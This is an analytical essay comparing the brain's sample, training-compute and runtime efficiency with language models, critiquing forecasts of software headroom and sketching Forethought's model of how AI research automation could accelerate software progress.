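Using Patel's estimate of sensory tokens instead of seconds removes 4 of the 5 orders of magnitude. We can't tell from the formula which count is right, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to text tokens.

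The brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five training runs because the formula couldn't fit them, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. If the brain receives one data point a second, it has 0.00001 data points per parameter.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes grants that undertraining is probably part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it. Byrnes thinks the brain's memory capacity is too small for this explanation, and that the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the formula to apply. The explanation also fits badly with how people's skills level off. If the brain had so much spare capacity, doubling a person's experience should remove 22 percent of their avoidable loss, at any age. But many people stop improving at their jobs long before their experience doubles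 for the last time.

It is still plausible that if people lived longer, they would learn more and evolution would have produced a different balance. But we can't use the formula to estimate how much compute that would save.

### Using more compute to save data

Experiments on small amounts of text show how far more compute can make up for limited data. The simplest method is to train on the same text repeatedly. Up to about four passes, this works almost as well as training on new text, but after many more the model starts to memorise the text.

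In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually made the model worse. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Performance then kept improving with model size, even at 140 times Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens.

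They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). The table shows how much more data the ordinary method would need to match each result. The limits for infinite size come from extrapolating the trend.

| Method | Saving in data |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times |
| The same method, infinitely large | 2.29 times |
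| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 5.17 times |

Training the five models takes 1.3e20 FLOP if each is trained for 16 passes over the text, as the tuning rule in the experiments implies. A compute-optimal run on the same text would train a model with 10 million parameters using 1.2e16 FLOP, about 11,000 times less, but the model would be much worse.

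Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) went further and reported a tenfold reduction in training data. Its ensemble, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned from 100 million tokens and matches an ordinary model trained on 1 billion. Nobody has shown that this reduction can be multiplied by the sevenfold limit from size, but even if it could, the combined factor of about 70 would be far smaller than the data gap of 200,000.

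An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every model in it has to process every token. Distillation can remove most of this extra runtime compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write synthetic text, then trained a single model on a mixture of this and the original text. The student was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of its advantage. It is more data-efficient than an ordinary model of the same size and takes no more compute to run. The gain in data efficiency and the saving in runtime compute both require more training compute.

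Synthetic text can also be based on relationships between documents, as in synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. A program finds pairs of similar documents in the training set. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then produces new documents for the main training run. In tests on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion training tokens, the method beat repeating the original data. It achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that a model got from 20 times as much unique text. The comparison held the number of training tokens equal, so it left out the compute for finding the pairs and for training and running the model that wrote the new documents.

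### Learning from imagined experience

In games and robotics, a learner can save data by building a model of its surroundings and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2, by Wang and colleagues (2024), does this for Atari video games. It learns to predict the result of each action. Before each move, it simulates the consequences of several possible actions, running more simulations for the most promising ones. As its predictions improve, it also reanalyses old experience to learn more from it.

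A standard test allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Researchers scale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. EfficientZero V2 has a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43 over 26 games. It beats the human score in 15 of them, but its results vary greatly from game to game.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
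| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program does best at fast games that reward the player often. It fails at games such as Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring and benefits from knowing what the objects on the screen are for. Simulation can help the program learn more from a reward it has already found, but does little to help it find the first one. Planning also takes compute before every move, so the program needs less data but more compute, both in training and at runtime.

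Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), separates the two stages more cleanly. It learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside that simulator. It was the first program to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. It did much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. Even when it had records of the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it learned most of what it could about the effects of its actions.

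This is a large saving over earlier programs, but 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and human beginners find diamonds much sooner. Language models have no close equivalent of this method. Their reinforcement learning mostly uses real attempts at tasks that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics and programming. A good simulator could save a lot of data for work where feedback is slow or expensive, but nobody has built one as general as a language model.

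### A gain in both

Some methods save both data and compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each training sequence came from a different random rule, so the model could predict the next step only by inferring the rule from the earlier steps. The researchers used a file-compression program to discard grids that were too simple or too chaotic.

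Training first on about 160 million tokens of this material made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It also reduced perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by up to 6 percent. Training first on ordinary web text worked less well, even with ten times as many tokens. Resetting the model's attention layers removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the model had learned a general skill of finding patterns in its context.

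The gain is small compared with the gaps in this subject, but it shows that a method can use less data without using more compute. A developer whose method wastes both can reduce both at once. The trade-offs above apply once the easy improvements have been made, and nobody knows how close today's methods are to that point.

### Using more training to save runtime compute

AI companies often do the opposite of the brain and train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal. Kim and colleagues cite ratios of about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's. For example, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2e23 FLOP. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have 34 billion parameters and take only 1.3e23 FLOP to train.

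Meta overtrained Llama 3.1, using 5.5 times as much training compute to get a model about a quarter of the size. The smaller model saves about 5e10 FLOP on each token it processes, so the savings exceed the extra training compute after 11 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 generated more than that every day in 2025, so overtraining is an easy choice for a popular model. But it also makes the model look less efficient in its use of data and training compute than its developer's methods allow. A comparison of Llama 3.1 with the brain therefore reflects Meta's business decision to overtrain as well as the quality of its software.

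Self-driving cars face a stricter version of the same problem because the model has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion 4-bit parameters. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, a model this small needs much more data than a larger one to reach the same standard, and may never reach it. This could explain part of the data gap in driving, but the formula's sevenfold limit suggests that part is modest, unless the small model is close to the point where more data stops helping.

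Better training methods can also reduce runtime compute indirectly. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of 2 to 4. The lower figure follows from Chinchilla's rule of scaling parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, since a quarter of the training compute is enough for half the parameters and half the tokens. If the developer shrinks only the model and not the data, runtime compute falls by a factor of 4.

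### From a runtime estimate to a training estimate

Forecasters have used these relationships to turn an estimate of the brain's speed into an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy on biological anchors, which works roughly like this:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per sample × number of samples

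For the first factor, Cotra started from the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s and assumed that an AI able to transform the economy would need about ten times as much. The second factor is how long the AI must act before it learns whether it did well, and Cotra considered values from seconds to years. Cotra took the third from machine learning, where the number of samples a model needed seemed to grow with its number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.

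Suppose a model runs at 1e16 FLOP/s and needs 1e15 samples. If each sample takes a second, training takes 1e31 FLOP. If each takes a day, training takes nearly 1e36 FLOP. If the model instead needed only a human lifetime of experience, about 1e9 seconds, training would take 1e25 FLOP. Only the last calculation uses the brain's sample efficiency. The first two combine the brain's speed with a neural network's data requirements, so most of the resulting compute comes from the assumption about data. Cotra included a version based on a human lifetime but gave it little weight.

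The method also magnifies errors in the estimated number of parameters. If the AI needs ten times as many parameters as estimated, it uses ten times as much compute per second and needs 6.3 times as many samples, so the estimate for training compute rises 63-fold. If the training data were fixed at one lifetime's worth, the estimate would rise only tenfold.

Byrnes shows the same contrast with the ratio of training compute to one year's runtime compute. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes quotes an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, that training could take several hundred million times as much compute as running the model for a year. The hypothetical model is in between, at about 380,000. If future AI learns as the brain does, a forecaster who uses the machine-learning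 ratio will greatly overestimate the compute needed to train it.

### Could one algorithm save both data and compute?

Byrnes expects that to happen. In 2025 he guessed that once someone discovers an algorithm like the brain's, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. Such an algorithm would need little data and little compute. An RTX 4090 running for twenty years would perform about 5e22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than the hypothetical model's training requires.

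Critics reply that most known ways of closing the data gap, such as larger networks, ensembles, simulators, planning and synthetic text, use more compute on each piece of real experience. They also doubt that the brain has a better learning rule than gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. Researchers have designed rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but these have not matched the standard methods on large models. On this view, much of the data gap comes from unfair comparisons and the brain's large size, and training a human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times more compute than a gaming card can provide.

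Byrnes's main answer is that the forecast is based on how much computation the brain appears to do and never depended much on sample efficiency. Byrnes puts that computation at 1e14 FLOP/s or less.

Another example is practice inside a simulator. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes imagines someone showing that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest. The 40 million games would still matter for understanding how it learned. People can't gain extra experience by rehearsing in their heads, because they take in little else while replaying a memory. Byrnes also finds it implausible that the brain runs many fast simulations unconsciously. Byrnes agrees, however, that simulated practice is useful for an engineer who has plenty of compute and little data.

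Byrnes thinks the critics' picture of the brain as an enormous language model is false, because people keep learning throughout their lives, they don't learn by directly copying the outputs they observe as a language model does, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. But Byrnes also accepts that the picture is coherent, since it would explain both why people learn from little data and why AI has yet to match them.

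How much more compute the brain uses in exchange for needing less data depends on its FLOP/s, which is uncertain. The table compares the brain with the hypothetical model.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Brain's compute per word ÷ model's per token | Model's training compute ÷ brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 8 | 24,000 |
| 1e14 | 83 | 2,400 |
| 1e15 | 830 | 240 |
| 1e17 | 83,000 | 2.4 |

The two ratios in each row multiply to the data gap of 200,000. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the brain would be almost entirely trading far more computation per word for far less data, and the critics would be broadly right. At Byrnes's 1e14, extra computation per word accounts for a factor of only 83, and the brain would be much more efficient than the model in both data and training compute. These figures already include any planning, replay or unconscious simulation, because all of it counts towards the brain's lifetime total.

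At the central estimate of 1e15, the brain still beats the model on both counts. Even allowing for the model's greater breadth of knowledge, this suggests that the exchange rates of today's methods are a poor guide to the best possible algorithm. They are a better guide to the next few years, when developers will mostly be improving existing methods. Byrnes's gaming card requires a total about 20 times smaller than the brain's central total, and the evidence for that further reduction is much weaker.

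The two sides disagree less about runtime. The critics accept that a human-level model might eventually run on a gaming card, because its developer could train a much larger model in a data centre and distil it. But they doubt that the distilled model could then improve itself much on the same card, because learning would still take far more compute than running.

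## Estimating how far software can improve, and the errors that come from mixing the comparisons

The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, so software could probably keep improving after it closes the training gap. Forecasters therefore add to that gap an estimate of how far software could go beyond the brain. The sum is the headroom, the number of orders of magnitude by which software could improve before reaching its effective limits.

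### Seven ways to beat the brain

Forethought puts the training gap for ASARA at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. To estimate how far software could improve beyond the brain, it lists seven ways a learner could do better than a person and guesses how much each could save.

| Possible gain | Reason | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | The brain has too many synapses for the amount it experiences | about 10 to 100,000 times |
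| Relevance of data | Experts spend little of their lives learning about their own field | 3 to 10 |
| Quality of data | AI could prepare better lessons than people do and demonstrate superhuman work | 3 to 300 |
| Physical constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and synapses respond only to what happens nearby | 3 to 100 |
| Variation between people | Some people learn far more than others with a similar brain | 3 to 10 |
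| Better learning algorithms | Evolution searches blindly and misses good designs | 3 to 30 |
| Coordination | Copies of an AI could exchange internal states instead of words | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the high figures gives 9e13, or about 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought puts the low end at 4 orders of magnitude. Six of the gains have a low figure of 3, and these multiply to 729, so a total of 4 orders of magnitude leaves a factor of roughly 10 for undertraining.

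Some of these ranges have supporting arguments. The figure for undertraining comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to the brain, which may not be valid. For variation between people, Forethought made a rough calculation in which doubling the compute used in lifetime learning is equivalent to adding about 30 IQ points. An extra 100 points would then take 3.3 doublings, or about ten times the compute.

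There is good reason to expect software to gain from avoiding the brain's physical constraints, but no way to calculate how much. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so whatever it learns at one position applies at all of them. The brain can't share synapses in this way. Gradient descent also adjusts every parameter according to the network's final error, while a synapse changes in response to its neighbours. Forethought says the effect is hard to estimate and suggests a gain of "maybe" 3 to 100 times. The range for better learning algorithms is just as uncertain.

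Forethought considers 14 OOMs extremely high and suspects that some of the gains overlap, so it cuts the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match the brain gives a total headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs.

Forethought's seven gains probably overlap. For example, the brain may need so many synapses partly because it can't share them, and that inefficiency would count under both undertraining and physical constraints. The savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured in language models also overlapped. In OOMs, the combined saving was about two thirds of the sum of the separate ones. If Forethought's gains overlapped as much, the top of its range would fall from 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to the cap of 10. The bottom would also fall, from 4 OOMs to 2.7, but Forethought did not lower it. Measurements of a few components of a small language model are only a rough guide to the limits of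 learning, but overlap should lower both ends of the range.

Adding up all the low figures and all the high figures also makes the range too wide if the guesses are independent. In that case, if every value in each range were equally likely on a scale of OOMs, the total would have a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs. But the guesses come from a small group of people who talked to one another, so they may well all be wrong in the same direction.

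Davidson and colleagues originally estimated a headroom of about 13 OOMs, with 5 to match the brain and 8 beyond it. They have since replaced the 8 with Forethought's range of 4 to 10, which gives a total of 9 to 15 OOMs and a midpoint of 12. Forethought's own midpoint is 11 because it assumes a training run of 1e28 FLOP, while Davidson and colleagues assume 1e29. If a system reached ASARA's ability with about 1e27 FLOP, as much as GPT-6 Astra used, the midpoint would be 10.

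### More from the same compute, or the same from less

A software gain of 10 OOMs can mean that a developer reaches the same ability with a ten-billionth of the compute, or that they use the same compute to reach an ability that would have taken ten billion times as much with the old software. Forethought calls these the limits "downwards" and "upwards". Its estimate is for the upward limit, and it thinks the downward limit could be much smaller.

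Treating the estimate as a reduction in training compute leads to absurd results. Sixteen OOMs below ASARA's 1e28 FLOP is 1e12 FLOP, half of what the hypothetical model uses to write one token. Even the midpoint of 11 OOMs would leave only 1e17 FLOP, about four minutes of work for one H100 chip, which is too little to train an AI researcher.

The upward reading avoids this problem but is harder to test. An AI trained with 1e28 FLOP, using software 11 OOMs better than ASARA's, should be as capable as one trained with 1e39 FLOP on ASARA's software. Nobody will ever do the second training run, so the comparison depends on assuming that more compute would keep producing more ability at scales far beyond any that developers have tried.

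The two limits can differ because the factor that better software saves often changes with scale. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a developer gains more by keeping compute high than by using the transformer to match an old model with less compute.

Distillation has the opposite effect. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that if a developer's best model took 1e25 FLOP to train, distillation won't let them build a better one with the same 1e25 FLOP. A forecaster who sees a rapid fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability can't infer that the best models are improving as fast at a fixed amount of compute.

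### Which efficiency each gain improves

Forethought adds up its seven gains as improvements in training efficiency, but they affect data and runtime compute in different ways.

| Possible gain | Data needed | Training compute | Runtime compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | More | Less | Less |
| Relevance of data | Less | Less | Little change |
| Quality of data | Less | Less | Little change |
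| Physical constraints | Less | Less | Probably less |
| Variation between people | Less | Less | Little change |
| Better learning algorithms | Probably less | Less | Depends on the algorithm |
| Coordination | No change | No change | Less for the same teamwork |

The largest gain comes from avoiding undertraining, but this makes sample efficiency worse. By the Chinchilla formula, a much smaller model can match the brain's loss if it trains on seven times as many data points as the brain gets.

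On the upward reading, which Forethought prefers, the learner needs much more extra data. If it kept the brain's 1e24 FLOP and split it optimally between size and data, then by the same formula it would have about 1e11 parameters and learn from 1.7e12 data points, 1,700 times as many as a person gets in thirty years. At one data point a second, collecting them would take 55,000 years. A developer with a large collection of text can supply that much data, but there may be no such collection for skills that people learn only by experience.

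A forecaster estimating how little data AI might need should therefore exclude both undertraining and coordination. This lowers the upper estimate from 14 orders of magnitude to 8.

The gain from undertraining may also be partly misattributed. In a comment on *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a reader suggests that many of the brain's synapses learn very little because each responds only to local signals. If only 1 percent of them learned anything, the formula would give almost the same compute for the equivalent model, since the result depends mainly on the number of data points. But about 2 of the 5 orders of magnitude would then come from leaving out useless synapses, which takes no extra data.

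More relevant or better data improves both sample efficiency and training compute efficiency without any change to the learner. A developer then needs less data and compute, but preparing the data takes work, and any compute that an AI uses to write it counts towards total training compute.

Coordination affects how much research a stock of chips can do, but it should not count towards the headroom in training. Researchers who could read one another's thoughts would achieve more as a team, but each would still have needed the same upbringing. Similarly, AI copies that exchange internal states get more done with the same runtime compute, but training them takes the same amount of compute. Coordination would count if the copies pooled what they learned so that each needed less training, but Forethought's estimate is about what large teams can achieve. Removing coordination lowers the total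 by half an OOM to one OOM.

### Five errors

The three gaps for the hypothetical model are 200,000 in data, 240 in training compute and 1/50 in runtime compute, or 5.3, 2.4 and −1.7 OOMs. Forecasters can misuse these gaps in several ways, and most of the mistakes are easy to detect with a little arithmetic.

The simplest error is to treat the data gap as the room for improvement in training compute efficiency. Dividing the model's 2.4e26 FLOP of training compute by the 200,000-fold data gap should then give the brain's compute, but it gives 1.2e21 FLOP, which is 833 times less than the brain uses. The difference arises because the data gap ignores the extra compute the brain uses for each word. Another sign of the error is that the estimated room for improvement changes with what counts as one datum, even though this choice doesn't affect how much compute either learner used.

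A second mistake is to treat the gaps as separate inefficiencies and add them. Adding the data and training compute gaps gives 5.3 + 2.4 = 7.7 OOMs, but the training gap already contains the data gap, offset by the brain's extra compute per word (5.3 − 2.9 = 2.4). Including the runtime gap lowers the sum to 6.0 OOMs, which is no more valid. Six OOMs below the model's training compute is about 2.5e20 FLOP, 4,000 times less than the brain's 1e24 FLOP. If an estimate of the gap to the brain implies training compute far below 1e24 FLOP, the forecaster has probably counted something twice.

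A developer can make a model cheaper to train and cheaper to run, but these savings don't multiply, because they apply to separate costs. If a car costs half as much to buy and half as much to fuel, the total cost of buying and fueling it falls to a half, not a quarter.

Even the correct training gap of 240 assumes equal runtime efficiency, which forecasters often don't state. If ten times as much training makes up for a tenfold cut in runtime compute, a model that matches a person on a fiftieth of the brain's runtime compute has a gap of 240 / 50 = 4.8, or 0.7 OOMs. With the same trade-off, a model that needs seven times the brain's runtime compute has a gap of 240 × 7 = 1,680, or 3.2 OOMs. Seven is the top of the range for equal work when reading and failures are included. A training gap stated without runtime compute could therefore be wrong by a factor of 50 in this example.

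Forethought states its assumption of equal runtime efficiency and explains that it follows from the definition of ASARA and an assumed company size, not from a measurement. It defines ASARA as AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It also imagines a company that runs ASARA on 1e21 FLOP/s, enough for a million workers at the brain's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s each. If the company had 1,000 human researchers, each would have 1,000 AI replacements, close to the 900 in the definition.

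The fourth error makes the estimate too low. It is to conclude that software has no room left to improve because the hypothetical model runs on a fiftieth of the brain's compute. Taken literally, this would put the headroom at −1.7 OOMs, which is impossible because software can't already be beyond a true limit. The model still uses 240 times as much compute as the brain to learn, and it isn't at a limit at runtime either. With four times as much training text, a model half its size could do as well on a hundredth of the brain's runtime compute. Like the bricks in the old bridge in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the brain's compute is enough but not necessarily the minimum.

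The last error is to count better data twice. Suppose that a factor of 10 in the training gap of 240 comes from training the model on poorly selected web pages, while people learn from parents, teachers and textbooks. Better text would close that part, leaving a factor of 24 for better algorithms. A forecaster who expects better algorithms to close the whole gap, and then multiplies by 10 for better text, gets 2,400 instead of 240. Better data can take AI beyond the brain only if it is better than the data people learn from, so only such data belongs in Forethought's factor of 3 to 300.

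The same mistake can happen with rates of progress. Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold software gain each year already includes better data, so adding a separate gain for expert examples would count them twice. A technique such as filtering text may also have been counted twice if it appears both as a reason why AI is catching up with the brain and as a way for it to go further.

Past gains from data may also be a poor guide to gains beyond the human level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that developers have so far mostly extracted knowledge that people already had. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any it has seen, often by thinking for a long time, which takes compute. Forethought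 expects this to be harder but still possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It adds that data in many areas has already been approaching the level of the best experts. If software progress has not slowed in those areas, the extra difficulty may be small.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

The engineer Jacob Cannell has made the most detailed case that the brain leaves little room for improvement. *Brain Efficiency* compares the brain with the limits that physics sets for ordinary computers. Sending signals along the brain's wiring would take at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and estimates of what the brain uses are within about a factor of ten of this. A much smaller brain with the same power would be hard to cool. People can also recognise what they see within a tenth of a second to a second, which gives the brain time for only about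 a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence, so its circuits for vision can't be wasting many.

Most of Cannell's essay concerns hardware, and he says it does not directly address software efficiency. A limit on the energy needed for each operation does not determine how many operations a learner needs. Cannell finds no evidence that the brain learns inefficiently, and estimates that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people to match them.

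One of Cannell's comparisons contains an arithmetic error. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero matched the best human Go players after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. To get this figure, Cannell multiplies 100,000 training updates by 4,000 positions per update and gets 4 million positions, at 100 positions per game. The correct product is 400 million positions, or 4 million games. By this method, AlphaZero needed about 100 times as many games as a professional plays in ten years. The correction supports Cannell's view that the brain learns efficiently, but also means AI has further to go to catch up.

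Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues against a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution arrived at similar brain designs in separate lineages, and AI researchers have since rediscovered the same general approach. As a technology matures, its designs approach a Pareto frontier, where improving one quality means giving up some of another. Cannell gives the example of video games, where programmers got the most out of each new generation of hardware within a few years. Nobody, however clever, is likely to get a modern game engine running on an old Atari console.

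Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI on graphics processors takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. That is 2 to 4 OOMs less than the 1e28 FLOP Forethought assumes for ASARA. Cannell's position is therefore compatible with most of the software improvement needed to match the brain's efficiency, and conflicts mainly with the further 4 to 10 OOMs of improvement beyond it.

But a Pareto frontier depends on the constraints. The brain has to run on 10 to 20 watts, learn from the experience of one body and start again with each child. A data centre can use a million times as much power and copy what one model has learned to all the others. Cannell accepts that weight sharing gives AI an advantage that would be difficult or impossible to reproduce on slow, brain-like hardware. The argument from evolution is good evidence that neural networks are a good general design. That is a good reason to expect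 less from better learning algorithms and from removing physical constraints, which together account for at most 3.5 of the 14 OOMs. It is little reason to expect less from better lessons or a better balance between model size and data, because neither needs a new kind of design.

Another objection to the estimate by Davidson and colleagues came from a reader, who argued that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a model of the world, and that evolution has already optimised much of this early learning. If so, better schooling would do little to reduce the total. Davidson replied that learning after the age of five or six could still become far more efficient, and that the objection doesn't address undertraining.

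The objection limits some of the gains. If one year out of thirty is indispensable and nothing can speed it up, the total can't fall by more than a factor of 30, or 15 if the first two years are indispensable. Forethought's gains from more relevant and better data multiply to between 9 and 3,000, so the objection would remove about two orders of magnitude from the top of the range. But the limit applies only to gains that leave early learning as it is, and a better learning algorithm could build the model of the world faster too. An AI researcher also may not need everything a toddler learns, such as how to walk.

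Other readers thought Forethought's ranges were much too narrow. One asked why better learning algorithms should give a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The learning algorithms item was meant to cover any improvements missing from the rest of the list, and its figure came from guesses by people with relevant knowledge. Davidson agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable, but maintained that the list still provides some evidence because readers can see how several of the estimates were made.

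That defence works for the distance to the brain, which starts from estimates of actual quantities, and works less well for the relevance of data. It is weak for the gains from algorithms and physical constraints. The cap of 10 OOMs is based on what Forethought finds believable, and physics doesn't rule out a higher figure.

One reason to doubt Forethought's estimate, which Forethought itself acknowledges, is that nobody has observed a gain in training efficiency this large. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and Forethought doesn't know of a much larger gain over any period. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early neural network for image recognition. A reader replied that other technologies have improved more, estimating that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between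 1969 and 2005. Davidson pointed out that transistors started far below biology's level, whereas most of the headroom in Forethought's estimate is above the brain's level.

A better reply is that the figures for GPT-2 and AlexNet are downward gains, while the estimate is for upward ones. Davidson agreed that this weakens the doubt. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains between 2012 and 2023 were less than 100-fold at small scales but in the thousands at the scale of notable models, which suggests that the difference between downward and upward gains is large. But even Epoch AI's higher estimate for the same period, 22,000-fold, is only 4.3 OOMs, and developers also greatly increased training compute over those eleven years. The bottom of Forethought's range is a factor of a million with no increase in compute.

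## What training and runtime efficiency do to a software intelligence explosion

How quickly AI could make gains of that size depends partly on whether better software reduces the compute needed to train AI or to run it. Suppose a laboratory like the one in Forethought's calculation for ASARA has 1e21 FLOP/s of computing power and an AI that took 1e28 FLOP to train. If the laboratory uses all its computing power to run the AI at the brain's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, it has the equivalent of a million experts. If it trains a new model instead, the training takes 1e28 / 1e21 = 1e7 seconds, or about 116 days.

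The first AI able to do an expert's work might need much more than 1e15 FLOP/s. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the possibility that it would need thousands of seconds to produce what an expert does in one. If the AI needed 1,000 times the brain's rate of computation, the laboratory could run the equivalent of only 1,000 experts, about as many researchers as a large AI company might employ.

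### Improving one efficiency at a time

Suppose better software cuts the computation needed to run the AI to a tenth. The laboratory can now run ten million AI workers of the same ability, perhaps within days. It can often make such gains without a new large training run, for example by storing parameters in fewer bits, reusing earlier calculations or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

A tenfold gain in training efficiency helps the laboratory when it trains its next model, but doesn't improve the workers already running. It can train an equally capable model in 12 days, or spend the full 116 days training a model as capable as one trained on 1e29 FLOP with the old software. It can also divide the gain between shorter training and a more capable model. In an example from Forethought, developers use a 30-fold gain to cut training time to a third and increase effective compute tenfold.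 With that gain, our laboratory would have the more capable model in 39 days.

If the AI learned as efficiently as the brain, training would take 1e24 FLOP, or about 17 minutes at 1e21 FLOP/s. A real run would take longer, because training proceeds in steps and each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. If a run needed 100,000 steps and each took at least a tenth of a second, it would last nearly three hours however many chips the laboratory had. Reinforcement learning can be slower still, since a model that practises on long programming tasks has to wait for its programs to run. People or AIs must also prepare the data, run experiments to choose the design and test the finished model. Once training takes a few hours, these other jobs would probably limit how quickly new models could be produced, and further gains in training efficiency would be more useful for making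 models smarter than for making training faster.

### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

More workers find improvements faster, but the improvements also get harder to find. Forethought shows how these two effects compete in a simple example that includes only runtime efficiency. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs.

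If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, though real software would reach a limit first.

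Progress stays at the same pace if each doubling of software takes exactly twice as much research as the last. Researchers measure the returns to software research with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the long run, r is about 0.6 in the example that fizzles and 1.7 in the one that explodes.

### The growth model

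Forethought also has a fuller model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, which starts when a company first uses ASARA and then holds its computing power constant. It has three equations:

- software growth per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)
- L = d × S

S is the level of software, R is the total research input, L is the labour of AI researchers and C is the compute available for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting speed. The last equation creates the feedback loop, because better software provides more research labour.

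The other three parameters determine how the loop behaves. λ measures how well research can be divided among people or AIs working at the same time, and is below 1 because they duplicate and interfere with one another's work. α is the importance of labour relative to experiments. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The middle estimates are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). With the middle estimates, the exponent is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so software grows about 3.5 percent faster after each doubling. Forethought writes p for λα and r for the ratio λα/β, which is 1.2 here. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

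The value of p determines how strongly r affects the pace of progress. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last with p at 1, but only 9 percent longer with p at 0.3. Even with p at 1, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months if the first doubling took a month.

Without a limit, software would become infinitely good in a finite time whenever r was above 1. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r by the same amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Progress then slows, with most of the possible improvement still ahead.

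The model has four inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel research, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

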